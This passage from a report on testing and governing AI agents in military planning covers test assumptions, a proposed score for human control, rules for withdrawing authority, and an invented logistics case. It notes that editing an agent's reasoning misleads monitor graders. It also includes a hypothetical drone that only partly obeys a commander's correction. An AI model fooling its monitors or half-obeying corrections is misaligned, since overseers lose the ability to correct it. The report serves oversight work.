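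More advanced statistics help with some of this. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a rule for when to stop testing. After each run, testers update an upper bound on the chance that the next run will reveal a kind of failure they haven't seen, and stop once that bound is low enough. But in its simplest form the method still assumes independent inputs from one unchanging source. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives statistical certificates for agents, warns against treating the certificates as unconditional safety claims, because they depend on assumptions that audits don't test, including that test results carry over to the field.

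### Eight assumptions behind established tests

Richard and colleagues looked for such assumptions across military testing as a whole. They screened 26 documents, mainly from the US, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then asked what each method takes for granted about the system under test, and found eight assumptions that agents weaken:

| Assumption | How an agent can break it |
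|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and try a sample of each | Moving a maintenance unit and removing a screening unit fall into one class |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sources to query |
| The connected tools and systems stay the same | A coalition partner's agent joins after certification |
| Repeated runs are independent and come from a stable process | A small difference in the first step changes all the later ones |
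| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes the agent's behaviour under the same version number |
| The goal stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities, perhaps because it misread the commander's intent |
| Parts that work alone also work together | Three valid plans assume different positions for the same forces |
| An operator can understand the system and stop it in time | The agent works faster than she can follow |

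The fifth assumption is easy to miss. In one scenario, an agent maintains a picture of the ships in an area and hands it to each new watch officer without marking which parts are observations and which are its own guesses. No rule requires a retest because nobody has installed new software, but the agent is now working from different information than it had when it passed its tests.

The main conclusion is that a test may be accurate and meet every procedural requirement, yet give decision-makers little reason to expect the same behaviour in the field. Richard and colleagues think evidence can still support narrower claims, and they list ten: three about what the agent may do, three about how it changes over time, and four about how several agents work together. For example, testers can examine the claim that "this agent proposes moves for six named companies, and software blocks any order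 without approval", whereas "this agent is safe for planning" is too broad for any available evidence to support.

Another of the ten claims is that testers can distinguish a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation. They first run the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory to measure how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis in which the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs.

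After fielding an agent, a unit can keep a frozen copy of the version that passed testing. Software gives the copy a sample of the live cases and compares its proposals with those of the working agent. If the proposals start to differ, a likely cause is the working agent's memory. The change may be harmless, as when the agent has learned that a road floods, but someone should investigate it.

Language models can grade an agent's recorded steps much faster than people can, but they are easy to mislead. In work that Richard and colleagues cite, editing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the graders' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues recommend using such graders to find cases that deserve a closer look, not for certification.

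The study has serious limits. It covers only public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. The researchers found their dozen interviewees through personal contacts. They tested no agents, and inferred the weaknesses from how agents and test methods work. They also left human supervision, the last assumption in the table, out of their ten claims, because assessing it needs experiments on people. The claims therefore don't cover the oversight that the Department of War has promised for Agent Network, alongside rigorous testing.

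### A running score for human control

In March 2026 Sahoo proposed measuring human control continuously during a mission. The Control Quality Score combines six measures, each from 0 to 1:

| Measure | How to compute it | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | How closely the agent's reading of its orders matches what the operator meant | 0.7 |
| Correction | The change in behaviour that a correction caused, divided by the change intended, relative to a target | 0.6 |
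| Agreement | 1 minus the largest gap between the agent's and the operator's confidence on any key question, relative to the widest gap allowed | 0.6 |
| Irreversibility | The share of the irreversibility budget that remains | 0.3 |
| Contact | 1 minus the time since the last confirmed check-in, relative to the longest time allowed | 0.5 |
| Group coherence | The share of agents that respond correctly and follow their last orders | 0.7 |

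The score is the lowest of the six, so a good result on one measure can't hide a bad one on another:

**CQS = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)**

Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. From 0.6 to 0.8, the operator checks in more often. From 0.4 to 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. From 0.2 to 0.4, every action needs explicit authorization, and below 0.2 the agents go to a safe state, such as returning to base. Any fall below 0.6 requires a review afterwards. To keep the measures current, the system occasionally sends a harmless correction, such as an instruction to turn a secondary sensor slightly, and checks whether the agent obeys.

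Sahoo illustrates this with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. False sensor data makes three of them register a valuable target nearby, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells them to ignore the target, but one drone moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the area. The score drops to 0.58, which restricts all eight to reversible actions. The commander then resets that drone's beliefs about the target, and the score recovers to 0.86.

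Nobody appears to have validated the score, and Sahoo says the measures still need calibration against real data. The example also seems to use two different targets for the correction ratio. It first counts a ratio of 0.92 as 0.92, which implies a target of 1, but later counts a ratio of 0.4 as 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6. With a target of 1 throughout, the score would have fallen to 0.40, the edge of the next band.

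The irreversibility measure triggers restrictions too soon. A drone with a budget of 5 scores below 0.6 once it has used more than 2, and may then take only reversible actions. The alert at 0.3 would come only after it had used 3.5. The agreement measure is also flawed, because it falls whenever the agent and the operator disagree, even if the agent has correctly spotted an ambush.

An enemy could also feed the agents false data to lower the score and make them stop. Sahoo calls this "denial-of-governance" and suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them slightly.

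Some of the measures are useful without the combined score. A unit can easily record the time since the last check-in and whether the agent obeys corrections. A bad result on either is a good reason to reduce the agent's authority. A high combined score shouldn't be used to widen that authority until somebody has shown that the score predicts fewer failures.

### Widening and withdrawing authority

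A commander should widen one thing at a time, such as the authority level, the area or the daily cap. If she changes all three and errors increase, nobody will know why. Before each step she should require:

- enough graded cases to put the upper bound below the threshold for that action
- no unexplained violation during the stage
- a measured catch rate for the reviewers, from planted proposals
- a recent drill in which staff took over the work

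Some events should withdraw authority immediately, before anyone knows whether they have done harm:

| Event | What happens at once | What restores the authority |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The new model gets no authority from the old one's record | It passes the stages itself |
| New or changed tool | Actions that could use the tool drop to "recommend" | New simulations and a period beside staff |
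| Unexplained action | The action, and any other that relies on the same data or memory, drops to "recommend" | Investigators find the cause and test the remedy |
| New theatre | The agent runs beside the local staff | Results from that theatre |

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) proposes a similar rule, under which any change to an agent's resources, model, prompt or rules requires a new certification. Testers can reuse the paper's test procedure for a new deployment, but not the results from an earlier one.

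Frequent retesting conflicts with US policy on speed. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the January strategy makes it a primary criterion for purchases that the latest models can be deployed within 30 days of public release. A board that meets monthly can waive test requirements that aren't in statute. If the test stages take ten weeks and the unit replaces its model every month, the agent will never complete them and so can't move to a higher level of authority.

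The unit can avoid this by keeping the old model in service while the new one runs beside it. It can also agree in advance which small changes need only a short test. Richard and colleagues point to US Food and Drug Administration guidance on plans for agreeing changes in advance for medical devices. Department of Defense testing guidance describes fixed test configurations for machine learning as "a thing of the past" and recommends that assessment continue after fielding. The cyber testing manual described in ExecutiveGov's *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (2026) also covers updates to systems already in use.

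Withdrawing authority can also do harm. If the network-defence agent loses its authority to quarantine automatically during an attack, the intruder gains time. The agent's schedule should name a fallback, such as a simple program that quarantines a workstation when two detectors agree. The fallback also gives an enemy less reason to provoke the agent into acting oddly to get it suspended.

Any officer on watch should be able to withdraw an agent's authority without asking permission. Only the commander who accepts the risk should restore or widen it, on advice from testers who don't work for the developer. According to Ceder, a governance board at Army Cyber Command decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised. A board brings more expertise to the decision, but the schedule should still name one person who accepts the risk.

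### Keeping staff able to take over

Withdrawing an agent's authority helps only if people can still do the work, and heavy automation tends to leave them less ready to take over. In research that Richard and colleagues cite, the time available to intervene is one of the best predictors of whether a person takes over successfully, and it often matters more than experience.

The unit should therefore switch the agent off without warning for half a day each month, when delays would be tolerable. Officers then plan the moves themselves, and a tester records how long the first sound order takes and how many they complete. If the agent normally handles 40 moves a day and the staff manage ten, the commander needs a list of which ten come first. The staff also need live access to the data they would use, because spreadsheets from before the agent arrived may be out of date.

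If a drill goes badly, the commander should add staff or lower the agent's daily cap until they can cope without it.

### One entry from approval to reinstatement

The entry for maintenance companies, with invented events, might go through these changes in 2026:

| Date | Event | Level afterwards | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 7 | Graders find 15 errors in 300 proposals from exercises, or 5% | Act after approval | Theatre commander |
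| October 20 | A company drives five hours to repair 30 vehicles and finds three | Recommend | Duty logistics officer |
| November 23 | The remedy passes its tests | Act after approval, with tighter conditions | Theatre commander |

On October 20 the duty logistics officer and the area that lost the company had both approved the order. Their screens showed the agent's claim that 30 vehicles were waiting, and every check in the schedule passed. When the company commander phoned, nobody could explain the number, so the duty officer withdrew the agent's authority within minutes. Her staff went back to checking the backlog by phone and writing the orders themselves.

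Investigators found the 30 vehicles mentioned in a note left in the agent's memory from an exercise two weeks earlier. They replayed the case 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. The agent proposed the mistaken move 17 times with the note and never without it. This leaves little doubt that the note caused the mistake, although 20 runs are too few to rule out a failure rate of 14% without the note.

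The schedule had a gap as well. It required a recent status report from the company that would move, but didn't require anyone to confirm the backlog at the destination. The unit now clears the agent's memory after each exercise, and the checker reads the backlog from the repair system itself. Testers repeated the 300 cases, found 14 errors, and ran the agent beside staff for two weeks. The reinstated entry reads:

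| Action and objects | Authority level | Conditions | Approver | Basis | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a reassignment order to any of the theatre's six maintenance companies | Act after approval | All earlier conditions apply, except that the agent now sends at most one order in 24 hours. The repair system confirms the backlog at the destination. Staff have cleared the agent's memory since the last exercise. | Duty logistics officer, theatre headquarters, with the agreement of the area that loses the company | No reservation applies. Error rate in the repeated tests was 4.7%, above the 3.8% at which approval pays. Staff passed a takeover drill on November 18. | December 31, 2026, or earlier if the model, the tools or the agent's task change, or if anyone reports an unexplained action |
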